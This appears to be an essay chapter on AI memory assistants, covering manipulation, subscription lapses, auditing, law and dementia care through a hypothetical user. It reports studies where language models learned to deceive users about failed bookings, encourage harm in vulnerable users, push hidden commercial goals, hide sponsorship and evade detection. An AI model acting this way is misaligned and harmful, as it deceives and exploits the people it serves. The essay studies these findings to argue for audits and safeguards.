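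The main objection is that some manipulation is obvious. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out that people usually notice nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, yet still call them manipulative. One reply is that only the manipulator's *intention* has to be hidden. Another is that open pressure isn't manipulation, because either it is too strong to resist, which makes it coercion, or the person gives in knowingly and has acted on a bad reason.

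On Robert Noggle's account, manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) starts from the idea that manipulation gets people to do things they weren't initially inclined to do, a description that also fits good advice. His narrower theory, first published in 1996, is that a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals, such as that beliefs should be true and emotions should fit the situation. Sunstein, who defends choice engines, has argued that influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. His 2025 book on manipulation proposes a right not to be manipulated, and its chapter *Artificial Intelligence* (Sunstein, 2025) warns that choice engines may be manipulative.

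These accounts give different answers in three cases that an assistant like Ruth's could easily produce.

| | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Departure from ideals (Noggle) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A renewal offer timed for when she is tired | Yes, if she can't tell why it came then | Only if it gives her a false belief or an unsuitable desire or emotion | Yes |
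| A true reminder chosen because it sells | Yes, unless the assistant discloses the reason | Yes, if she thinks it was chosen for her benefit | Probably not |
| A silence that earns money | Only if she expects a warning | Only if it leads her to believe nothing is due | Unclear, since she makes no choice |

In the first case, Ruth gets a message at eleven at night saying "Keep your streaming service? Tap yes." The company has noticed that she agrees to more when she is tired. Sunstein's account seems to describe the problem best, because the company picked the hour when she would think least. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) offers some evidence that such moments matter. It reports that susceptibility to manipulative AI messages varied with framing and context, and concludes that susceptibility is not necessarily a fixed trait. But a late hour alone doesn't make a message manipulative, since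 a reminder at eleven may be Ruth's last chance to take her tablet. A company could test its timing by asking the same users again the next morning. If many of them reverse a decision they made at eleven, it should stop asking at that hour.

In the second case, Ruth is low on olive oil and tomorrow is her sister's birthday. The assistant mentions only the oil, because a shop pays for the sale. Everything it says is true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia allows that merely selecting which facts to present might be manipulative, and gives the example of nutrition labels that draw shoppers' attention to health rather than taste. Sunstein's account has trouble counting this as manipulation, because Ruth can think about the oil as carefully as she likes. The problem is her false belief that the assistant chose the reminder for her sake.

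The operator might reply that an assistant has to select what to mention because it can't mention everything. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers there are bound to bump into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man on his way to a job interview who uses the crowding as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

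### Whether silence can manipulate

The third case is the hardest, because every account describes manipulation as a kind of influence, and an assistant that says nothing may not seem to influence anyone. Whether it does depends on what Ruth has learned to expect. If the assistant has never dealt with subscriptions and has told her so, its silence gives her no information. If it normally warns her about renewals and misses this one because of a software fault, the company has failed in a duty but hasn't manipulated her. But if it warns her about every renewal except those that earn the company a commission, the company is using her belief that silence means nothing is due to keep her from checking.

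Withholding a reminder is usually a breach of duty, and it becomes manipulation when a company exploits an expectation it has encouraged. The streaming company's silence is less clearly wrong. Ruth has no reason to expect its help, though it designed a trial that makes the most money when people forget to cancel.

Breach of duty is usually the more practical charge, because Ruth is unlikely to get the evidence of the company's intent that she would need to show manipulation. For a breach, she only needs to show that the assistant had committed to warning her, predicted the lapse and didn't mention it. Manipulation still matters for deciding how serious the wrong was, because a company that skews its reminders has used her trust against her.

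### How much forgetting is worth

Forgetful customers are worth a great deal to some companies. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) measures this using card replacements. When a bank replaces an expired, lost or stolen card, the customer usually has to give each subscription company the new details, and so has to decide whether to keep a subscription that would otherwise have renewed automatically. If customers were already making that decision every month, a new card would make little difference.

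Einav and colleagues followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten American services, using records from a large payment card network. The services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month around a card replacement. The same accounts' spending on groceries and petrol recovered completely, so the disruption of changing cards doesn't seem to explain the difference.

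To estimate revenue from these figures, Einav and colleagues built a model in which a service's value to each customer changes from month to month. Each month, a customer notices the subscription with probability λ and cancels if it is no longer worth the price. A customer who doesn't notice it keeps paying. The average estimate of λ was 0.18. At that rate, someone who had permanently stopped wanting a service would have about a 30% chance of not noticing the subscription for the next six months (0.82⁶).

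Inattentive customers brought in 87% more revenue on average than customers who paid attention every month. The increase ranged from 14% at one service to 230% at another, where the average subscription lasted 14.2 months instead of 3.9.

A second model, in which customers notice but find cancelling a nuisance, fits the data nearly as well and gives an average increase of 120%. The card records can't separate the two explanations. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably more important, partly because nearly 90% of people in a survey underestimated their subscription spending. The difference matters for Ruth's assistant because a reminder isn't enough help for someone who dreads cancelling.

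The 87% figure is also calculated with the number of sign-ups held fixed. In a field experiment with a European newspaper, fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, so customers partly foresee their own forgetfulness and the companies' overall gain is probably smaller. Even so, the ten services could earn this money without predicting individual customers' lapses. With a model that predicts lapses, they could identify which customers to leave undisturbed.

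### Software that learns whom to exploit

A company might end up exploiting its users' weaknesses without deciding to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of rated conversations, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

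In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while still advising everyone else properly. Treating all users the same way would have displeased one of the two groups, so the model got the best ratings by telling them apart.

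In a setting closer to Ruth's situation, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Because users gave poor ratings when they heard about errors, the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

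Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Rare targeting is easy to miss because a random sample of 100 conversations would include only two from the vulnerable 2% on average, and about 13% of such samples would include none.

The users were simulated, and the researchers decided what the vulnerable ones would reward, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, not that any company's assistant does it. Larger models from another family also learned harmful behaviour, though even the largest, with 27 billion parameters, is small by current standards. None of the settings involved forgetting, but lapses look like an especially easy target for this training, because users can't give a bad rating for a missed warning they never find out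 about.

The nearest test on current models gives them a hidden goal instead of training them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) studied 15 models playing customer service assistants in 540 everyday scenarios. The researchers first asked each model which of two options it would recommend, such as a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. Then they told it, in instructions the customer couldn't see, to get the customer to take the other one. Each customer also mentioned something personal, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or its opposite, "Money is not an issue for me right now".

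This design separates pushing a product from exploiting a weakness. Jiang and colleagues measured how often a reply used the customer's situation as a reason to take the promoted option, then calculated:

targeting = (rate with the goal − rate without it, for vulnerable customers) − (the same difference for the others)

In an example with invented rates, the goal raises exploitation from 5% to 25% among customers short of money and from 4% to 14% among the rest. Targeting is the difference between the two increases, 20 − 10, or 10 percentage points.

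Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. Among the nine open models, targeting was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money troubles. The newest Gemini model tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 19.4 and 21.6. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol almost never pushed the goal, and GPT-5.4 mini exploited customers less when they were short of money, so capable models don't inevitably behave this way. The models exploited customers slightly less if the customers said they didn't understand the subject than if they said they did.

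Jiang and colleagues told the models what to sell, and the customers stated their vulnerabilities, which a lapse model would have to infer. Williams and colleagues' model learned whom to exploit without being told. The two studies make it plausible that an assistant with a commercial goal and a lapse model would use predicted lapses to pursue that goal, but nobody seems to have tested that combination.

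A mild suggestion can be enough to bias a model's advice. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to help people book flights and suggested, but did not require, that they favour sponsoring airlines. More than half the time, 18 of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost nearly twice as much. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer, so they adjusted their advice to what they had inferred about the person. Many also failed to mention the sponsorship. The omission rate was 89% for GPT-5.1 and 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus, though Claude recommended the sponsored flight only 28% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave better.

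These studies examined what models wrote, not how people responded. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 233 people made imaginary financial and emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Jiang and colleagues report that people's odds of choosing the worse option were five to eight times higher when the adviser had a hidden objective, but people still rated these advisers as helpful. Satisfaction scores would therefore be a poor way to detect manipulation. Jiang and colleagues also cite *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study of 10,101 people, which found that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict how well they work, so a company has to measure both.

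### Memory power asymmetry

An assistant that never exploits Ruth still has an advantage over her, because it remembers their dealings and she mostly doesn't. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) calls this advantage *memory power asymmetry*, an imbalance of power that arises when one party can record, keep, retrieve and combine their shared history much better than the other. It differs from an ordinary information gap because both parties were present when the information arose. For example, Ruth told the assistant in March that she felt foolish about an unwanted magazine subscription, but by November only the assistant can quote what she said.

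Dorri and Zwick describe four ways a company's better memory gives it power over users. The company can choose which past episodes to bring up. It can settle disputes about what happened, since it has the transcript. Its users come to depend on a history they can't take elsewhere. And over the years it learns each user's fears, temptations and weak moments. A lapse model is designed to do this for one kind of weakness.

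They propose six remedies:

1. Organise the memory around the user's goals rather than the company's.
2. Let users see what the system remembers, learn why it brought something up, and challenge it.
3. Build in forgetting, through expiry dates and resets.
4. Support people's own memories rather than replacing them.
5. Keep memories from one part of life out of others, so that viewing habits don't affect a loan.
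6. Set up outside oversight, with limits on storage, rights to move and erase data, and independent audits.

The paper is purely theoretical, and its predictions still need testing, including that a moderate asymmetry improves well-being and a large one reduces it. It is also hard to apply to memory aids, because Dorri and Zwick value *mutual* forgetting, which lets people forgive each other and change. Ruth uses the assistant because it remembers what she forgets, so an assistant that forgot at the same rate would be useless to her. She needs control over what the memory is used for, so the first and fifth remedies matter more for her than the third.

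Users currently have little control over what assistants save about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about its users. They came from 65 of the 80 people who had obtained their records under European data protection law and donated them. Only 4% of the memories followed an explicit request to remember something, though requests were identified by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so a few may have been missed. About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the law defines it, and 52% described the user's mental life, usually desires. One memory recorded a fear of failure over career decisions. Most of the memories (84%) were directly grounded in what the user had said.

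### Safeguards inside the company

A *duty of loyalty* would require the company to put Ruth's interests ahead of its own when it uses what it knows about her, as a lawyer must for a client. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2016 that companies holding sensitive personal data should owe such duties. One way to apply the duty to lapses is to ask whether the assistant would have stayed silent if the renewal had earned its operator nothing.

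Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a business living on advertising will keep running into conflicts between that duty and loyalty to its users. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of AI platforms, argues that limits on advertising reduce commercial interference but also remove revenue that can pay for useful service to people who would get none under subscriptions alone. A narrower duty would avoid much of this conflict by letting the operator sell advertisements but not earn money from a lapse that its system had predicted and not mentioned to the user.

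Limits on use are easier to enforce than loyalty because they don't require anyone to judge motives. The company would use lapse data only to help the user, and would keep it from the people and software that handle advertising, pricing and sales. But a marketing team without access to the lapse model could still infer much of the same information from unopened emails and late cancellations. Williams and colleagues' experiment suggests that training on user ratings can also turn lapses against the user, even if no one shares the data, so the limits should cover training as well.

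*Access* would let Ruth see the estimates and challenge them, as Duolingo's learners did. She should be able to see a statement like "You often miss renewals and rarely miss tablets", because a list of saved memories would include "Ruth has a streaming trial" but not the 0.60. She should also be able to see the lapses the assistant predicted but didn't mention. She might forget to look, so the assistant could show her these once a month. Anyone who shares her account could also see this information, and she may not want her daughter to read a report on her memory.

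*Deletion* has its own risks. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of someone who tells an assistant to forget a peanut allergy, forgets having done so, and ends up in hospital after it orders lunch. Before Ruth erases her record of missed tablets, the assistant should tell her what help she will lose, and it could offer to keep the reminder while deleting the history. Frazier and Joseph also doubt that users could trust a company to remove deleted memories from every backup and training set. If Ruth can't move her record to a competitor, deleting it when she leaves means starting again with the new assistant, which discourages her from switching.

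Users can do a little to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a request of about thirty tokens to a question removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models tested, except where the sponsored product was harmful. This works for someone who is asking for advice, but it can't help Ruth with the trial, because she would have to remember the renewal to ask about it.

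### Auditing reminders by who profits

The most direct check is to compare how often the assistant gives reminders that cost the provider money with how often it gives reminders that earn the provider money. An auditor could set up 400 test accounts, each with a predicted lapse that is equally likely and equally harmful to the user. In half of them, the provider would profit from the lapse. In the other half, it would profit from the reminder, perhaps through a commission on something the user had planned to buy. Suppose the assistant gives the reminder in 60% of the first group and 90% of the second. That 30-point gap, with a margin of error of about 8 points, would be unlikely to be due to chance.

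The average could still hide the worst behaviour. If the assistant went silent only with the 2% of users least likely to notice, its overall rate would fall from 90% to about 88%, and an audit of this size would miss the change. Many of the test accounts should therefore resemble those users' accounts, with unopened bills and past charges that nobody questioned.

An operator could also bias the estimates instead of the decisions. Suppose the assistant gives a 20% chance of a lapse to two groups of payments. If users forget 20% of the payments that earn the operator nothing and 40% of those that earn it a commission, the assistant is underestimating lapses in the group that earns the operator money. Auditors should therefore check calibration separately for each group.

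Auditors can't catch every misuse of predicted lapses by reading the assistant's messages. Jiang and colleagues trained software to recognise replies that exploited a customer's situation, and it was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% with the customer's message as well. When the models writing the replies had instructions to hide the goal, the software did little better than chance at telling whether the operator had ordered the push. Training it on several styles of concealment helped a lot, but such software can't detect an assistant exploiting a lapse by saying nothing. Auditors therefore also need a log of the lapses that the assistant predicted but didn't mention, which conflicts with deleting lapse data quickly. Keeping individual entries for perhaps three months, and only totals after that, would be a reasonable compromise.

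Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require businesses to register their commercial goals, so auditors would not have to guess them. For Ruth's assistant, the register would list every company that pays the operator when she buys, renews or fails to cancel.

### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act has banned two practices relevant to lapses since 2 February 2025. The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The second covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply whether the distortion is the aim or only the effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

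Both bans apply only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". Losing one month's streaming fee almost certainly isn't significant harm, but losing all of one's savings would be. The first ban also counts harm to a group, so a regulator could argue that small losses add up across a million customers. The second would cover a system that exploited a weakness due to Ruth's age, but not her being busy on Friday. It is also unclear whether withholding a reminder counts as a technique. The bans are aimed at the worst abuses, including those against people with dementia, and probably don't cover most cases where a company profits by not reminding a user.

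Subscription laws deal with smaller losses. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires companies to send a reminder before a free or discounted trial turns into a full-price subscription, and generally at least every six months after that. The Act would cover Ruth's trial. But these duties don't apply until ministers bring them into force, and in 2025 the government delayed the planned start from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest.

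The effect may also be smaller than the American card data suggest. Einav and colleagues estimate that making customers actively choose every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue from inattention. The British Act requires only a reminder, so someone who doesn't read it will keep paying.

The United States has no general federal duty to send renewal reminders. A 2010 law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, requires online sellers to disclose the terms, get informed consent and offer a simple way to cancel. The Federal Trade Commission dropped a proposed annual reminder from its broader "click-to-cancel" rule before adopting it in 2024. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, before its main provisions took effect, because the Commission had skipped a required economic analysis. Wu and colleagues note that hiding prices or sponsorship could still break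 the general federal ban on deceptive practices.

Some states go further. California requires annual reminders for automatically renewing subscriptions if the contract was made or extended since July 2025. It also requires a notice 3 to 21 days before a free trial ends, but only if the trial lasts more than 31 days. A company can avoid that notice by offering a one-month trial, as Ruth's did.

All these subscription laws place the duty on the seller, but an assistant could undo their effect. Ruth's assistant reads her email and shows her what it considers important. If it files the streaming company's notice under promotions, the company has obeyed the law, but Ruth still doesn't know about the renewal. An assistant that sorts a user's mail should therefore show them legally required notices, however disruptive it expects the interruption to be, unless they have asked it not to.

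## Serving users whose capacity to decide is declining

Suppose Ruth is now 76 and has early dementia. Most evenings she would forget her tablet without a reminder, and she sometimes asks the same question three times in an hour. She is still quite sure that she wants to live in her own home. Her assistant has many more lapses to correct, but better reminders won't be enough, because a reminder leaves the decision to Ruth, and she may not always be able to make it.

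In law and ethics, *capacity* is the ability to make a particular decision for oneself at a particular time. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test. Everyone has capacity unless someone establishes, on the balance of probabilities, that they lack it. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The relevant information includes the likely consequences of deciding either way or not deciding. Ruth's age and diagnosis aren't enough to show that she lacks capacity, and neither is an unwise choice.

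The test applies to one decision at a time because some decisions demand much more than others. Compassion in Dying's *Making decisions in someone's best interests* gives the example of a person with advanced dementia who can choose today's meal but can't decide whether to refuse resuscitation. Ruth may be able to decide whether to keep a streaming service but not whether to borrow against her house. Her abilities also vary over time, so after breakfast she may easily make a decision that she can't make at nine in the evening. An assistant that permanently treated her as incapable after her diagnosis would take away decisions she can still make.

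A lapse model doesn't measure capacity. If Ruth forgets her tablet on eight evenings out of ten, that is evidence about her memory for intentions, but it shows little about whether she can weigh the risk of a clot against the nuisance of bruising. Under the Act, someone who can retain information for only a short time may still be able to decide, so Ruth needs to remember the facts only long enough to choose.

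An assistant can help a user weigh two options by keeping both, and their consequences, on the screen while she thinks. Bennett, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *Assistive technologies for people with dementia*, suggest that technologies that support memory or break a complex choice into manageable steps might let people make their own health care decisions for longer. They also found very little research on using such technologies to plan future care.

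### Supporting a decision or making it for someone

If Ruth can't make a decision even with all practicable help, English law lets someone else make it in her *best interests*. That person must consider her beliefs and values and her past and present wishes, especially anything relevant she wrote when she had capacity. Her wishes count for a lot, but the person doesn't always have to follow them. They must also involve her as far as they reasonably can, consult the people who care for her where practicable, and consider whether she is likely to regain capacity and whether a less restrictive option would work as well.

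The alternative is *supported decision-making*, which means helping a person understand, remember and express a choice instead of making it for them. In *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities argues that Article 12 of the UN disability convention, which guarantees disabled people equal recognition before the law, requires countries to replace the best-interests approach with supported decision-making. The Committee distinguishes mental capacity, meaning decision-making skills, which vary from person to person, from *legal capacity*, the right to make decisions that count in law. It holds that everyone has legal capacity and that poor decision-making skills never justify removing it.

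The Committee objects that people apply tests like England's in a discriminatory way to those with disabilities, and that the tests presume an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone else's mind. If supporters can't find out what a person wants after significant efforts, the Committee says they should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Its criticism still applies when assessors judge each decision separately, because it objects to removing legal capacity even for a single decision. General comments guide the reading of the convention but don't change English law by themselves. The International Disability Alliance (2025) records the Committee still urging countries to abolish all forms of substitute decision-making.

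Suppose Ruth tells her assistant that she wants to stop taking her blood thinner because it makes her bruise. The two approaches would require the following.

| | Best interests | Supported decision-making |
|---|---|---|
| Before she decides | Explain the risk in words she can follow, at a good time of day | The same, if she wants the help |
| She understands the risk and refuses | Stop the reminders and suggest that she tell her doctor | The same |
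| She can't weigh the risk, even with help | Refer the question to the people who may decide for her, and report what she has said | Help her supporters work out what she wants, and follow that |
| She tells the assistant to stop helping | Treat this as important evidence of her wishes | Stop |

An assistant can usually satisfy both approaches, since both begin with a good explanation. The Committee's objection to judging minds applies especially strongly to software, which can only guess how much Ruth understands from her pauses and repeated questions. A company shouldn't remove her choices based on that guess.

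The Committee's approach is harder to accept when someone else is shaping what Ruth wants. Suppose a caller convinces her that her savings are in danger and that she must transfer them to him. If she can't grasp that she will never see the money again, sending it carries out the caller's wishes rather than hers. The Committee does want people protected from undue influence, including deception, but in ways that respect their right to take risks and make mistakes. An assistant that delayed the payment while it got someone Ruth trusts on the phone would probably be compatible with both approaches.

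Neither approach gives the assistant authority to decide for Ruth. Under the Act, she can't appoint software as her attorney, because an attorney must be an adult or, for property and money only, a trust corporation. Someone who acts for her in her care must reasonably believe at the time that she lacks capacity for that decision and that the act is in her best interests. A box her daughter ticked in March doesn't show that anyone believes Ruth lacks capacity one evening in November. The Act's main code of practice predates assistants of this kind. It dates from 2007 and nobody has updated it, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*.

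### Whether earlier wishes still bind

At 71, Ruth could resolve a conflict between an old instruction and a new objection because she understood both, but at 76 she may object to an instruction without understanding why she gave it. Philosophers have debated this problem mainly using cases about life-and-death decisions.

Ronald Dworkin, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), observed that one can consider a person with dementia as she is now or in light of her whole life, of which dementia is the last stage. He later gave the example of a woman called Margo, which Cowley (2018) retells in *Dementia, identity and the role of friends*. Margo recognises no family or friends and remembers nothing of her life, but she seems full of childish delight. Before her dementia, she signed a refusal of life-saving treatment. She now has pneumonia, which is easy to treat but fatal if untreated. Dworkin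 concludes that doctors should respect the refusal and let her die.

One of Dworkin's reasons is *precedent autonomy*, the authority of a decision a person made in advance about circumstances like these. The other concerns Margo's welfare. Dworkin distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as enjoying an afternoon, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* sets out his view that it would be cruel to make the last part of Margo's life conflict with her critical interests, even though she no longer remembers them.

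Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten death. People who sign such directives can't know how dementia will feel to them. Her moral objection is that the person who will suffer or die is the patient as she is now. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), Dresser adds that ending the lives of people with dementia who face no clear threat to their present well-being would conflict with accepted duties to vulnerable people. She wants doctors and families to examine how each option would affect the patient and reject those that would cause pain or distress.

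A third position holds that the patient's present wishes can be about more than comfort. Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* disputes Dworkin's claims that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy. Jaworska focuses on whether someone can still value things, which is more than wanting them. Ruth might forget the name of her choir and still think it important not to let the other altos down. She would then have her own reason for going to rehearsals, even though she would need help getting there.

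An assistant needs a way to handle cases like Ruth's, but it doesn't have to settle the argument about Margo, because instructions to a device are seldom a matter of life and death and most are easy to reverse. At 71, Ruth told her assistant never to share videos of her looking confused, and to keep the television off before six because she thought of herself as a reader. Now she happily lets visitors film her singing in her nightdress, and she cries when the quiz shows won't come on.

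The assistant should keep the videos private, because this protects something she cared about and deprives her of nothing she would notice today. It should turn on the television. She can no longer follow a novel, so the old rule doesn't restore the life it was meant to protect, and it upsets her every morning. Dworkin could accept turning on the television if daytime television never affected Ruth's critical interests, and Dresser could accept keeping the videos private because it doesn't harm her. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* (Nordgren, 2017) quotes similar guidance from Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which holds that neither past nor present wishes automatically take precedence and that the decision should depend on how strong the wishes are, how important the matter is and how much distress it is causing.

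English law makes only advance refusals of medical treatment binding, so Ruth's instruction about videos is evidence of her wishes rather than a command. But the limits on those refusals would make good rules for devices too. A refusal fails if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it, or if circumstances she didn't anticipate would have changed her mind. Ruth could also name someone who may revise her instructions when she no longer can. And she could specify when an instruction starts, which the UN Committee thinks the person should decide for herself, without a test of mental capacity. For example, she could tell the assistant to check large payments with her daughter from her eightieth birthday, which wouldn't require anyone to assess her mind.

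### Consent that lasts, and refusing the device

Ruth agreed five years ago to wear glasses with a camera. She no longer remembers agreeing, so each morning she puts them on as if nobody had told her about the camera.

For *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* (2019), Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues interviewed 20 health professionals and researchers in Switzerland, Germany and Italy. Most of them favoured letting people record their wishes about devices before their dementia advanced. They also noted that someone may later revoke that consent, in words or through distress, and proposed watching for agitation or discomfort. One interviewee worried that a robot might not notice a patient's dislike of it. This is a serious worry for an AI assistant, because it has to detect when the patient is refusing its own help.

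The law has moved towards giving present feelings more weight. On 2 June 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that a person who lacks capacity under the Act may still validly consent to confinement, such as living in a locked care home. She must be aware of her surroundings, have a basic understanding and be able to express acceptance. Government guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), warns that compliance isn't the same as consent and tells staff to consider behaviour, including attempts to leave and pushing carers away, as well as words.

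The ruling alarmed disability charities, according to the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people*. Under the old test, confining someone who couldn't consent triggered a process with two independent assessors, a representative and a route to court. The government expects far fewer people to go through that process in the long term. Both the ruling's reasoning and the charities' alarm apply to gadgets like Ruth's glasses, though the ruling isn't about gadgets. Ruth's contentment is evidence that she accepts the glasses, but it is easy to overestimate, since she may leave them on only because she has forgotten that they contain a camera.

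When someone with dementia refuses help, Nordgren thinks the default should be to accept the "no". The refusal may come from confusion, but it may equally be a sensible response to a loss of privacy or to a carer who talks to her like a child. Nordgren lists eight ways to influence a person who refuses:

1. Adapt the information to her understanding.
2. Rephrase the question.
3. Give reasons.
4. Nudge her.
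5. Offer a reward.
6. Appeal to a doctor's authority.
7. Deceive her.
8. Coerce her.

The first three put no pressure on her, and the last two control her completely. Nordgren would allow more pressure for food, washing and medicine than for technology, because a person needs those to stay alive and well, while most devices are useful extras. Pressure is also harder to justify if the patient has to pay for the device.

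He doubts that relatives could justify hiding a location tracker in a person's shoes, since someone could walk with her instead. But he thinks hidden floor sensors might be acceptable for someone who falls very often. The difference seems to be that a fall can be dangerous within hours and a person with severe dementia may be unable to press an alarm. The distinction is reasonable, but his argument against the tracker depends on someone being free to walk with her. A family with nobody free may say that it must choose between a hidden tracker and a locked door.

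An assistant can renew Ruth's consent without making her sign anything. It can briefly say what it is doing when she puts the glasses on, and ask again when it gains a new function or when she seems surprised by it. It should treat taking the glasses off, covering the lens or repeatedly unplugging the speaker as a refusal until someone has talked to her. Her daughter should not be able to turn the camera back on remotely, because Ruth's refusal would then have no effect. A company that counts only active users would see her unplugged speaker as a technical fault, so it should check how often people with dementia disconnect their devices and ask them why.

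### Comforting falsehoods

Some evenings Ruth asks when her mother is coming to collect her. Her mother died 30 years ago. If the assistant tells her this, she may grieve as if hearing it for the first time, and ask again within the hour. If it says "She'll be here soon", Ruth will probably settle.

The professionals Wangmo and colleagues interviewed disagreed about a milder case, robot pets that patients mistake for living animals. One doctor felt that using them deceived people and connected this with dignity. Another saw no ethical problem, compared the patient to a child playing with a toy car, and said the main thing is to feel comfortable. These opinions don't show which approach leaves patients calmer or more trusting.

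A robot cat lets its owner form a false belief, whereas an assistant that promises Ruth her mother is coming states a falsehood. That difference matters more for a memory aid than for a toy because Ruth relies on the assistant for facts about her own life that she can't check. For the same reason, REMORA's designers told it to admit when it had no record. The lie could also lead her to put on her coat and wait outside.

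The assistant can usually say something true without being cruel. For example, "You're thinking about your mum. Shall we look at her photograph?" responds to what is probably behind Ruth's question without telling her that her mother has died. If Ruth asks directly whether her mother is dead, the assistant should tell her gently. If she asked it at 71 not to keep bringing up bereavements, it can follow that instruction by changing the subject, without making anything up.

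### What people with dementia and their carers want

For *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* (2025), Löbe and Petersen interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 family carers in Germany. They used illustrated stories to describe three technologies: a GPS bracelet, a camera system that detects negative emotions and alerts a carer, and tools that help someone dress.

Interviewees liked the bracelet best because it could let people go out alone and worry less about getting lost, but many rejected constant tracking. Some carers would restrict a relative's privacy to keep them safe, while some people with dementia would accept more danger to stay private. Others with dementia were afraid of accidents and didn't want to go out alone even with a bracelet. One man predicted that if someone kept walking to a lake after being told not to, the family would know and would reproach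 him.

The interviewees were much more critical of the emotion detector. Carers and people with dementia both defended the right to be angry as long as it endangers nobody, and one carer compared constant calming to drugging a person. Opinions of the dressing tools depended on how much the tools decided. Some interviewees accepted a device that suggested the order in which to put clothes on, but many objected to one that chose the clothes and couldn't be overruled. One carer thought a man might take instructions more readily from a clothes hanger than from the person looking after him, but the people with dementia generally preferred human help.

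Professionals also disagree about how to weigh safety against privacy. AboJabel, Welsch and Schicktanz (2024) interviewed 35 experts for *Cross-cultural perspectives on intelligent assistive technology in dementia care*. The 15 Israelis put safety ahead of privacy, while the 20 Germans emphasised worries about privacy. A company that chose one sharing setting for every country would therefore favour one group's priorities over the other's.

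Samples this small can identify concerns but can't show how common they are. All but two of the people with dementia in Löbe and Petersen's study were at an early stage, and most were judging devices they had never used. Many turned the devices down but could imagine wanting them if their dementia progressed. By the time they want a bracelet, they may be unable to consent to one. The study also suggests that a carer's answer is a poor substitute for the user's own, especially about privacy. Ruth's daughter, for example, may choose more tracking than Ruth would, even if she knows her mother well.

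### What an assistant can miss

A user with declining memory depends on the assistant's account of what happened, so the account has to include what mattered. London, Razin and colleagues argue in *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults* that assistants may lack *moral discernment*, meaning they fail to notice a morally relevant feature of a situation or recognize its importance.

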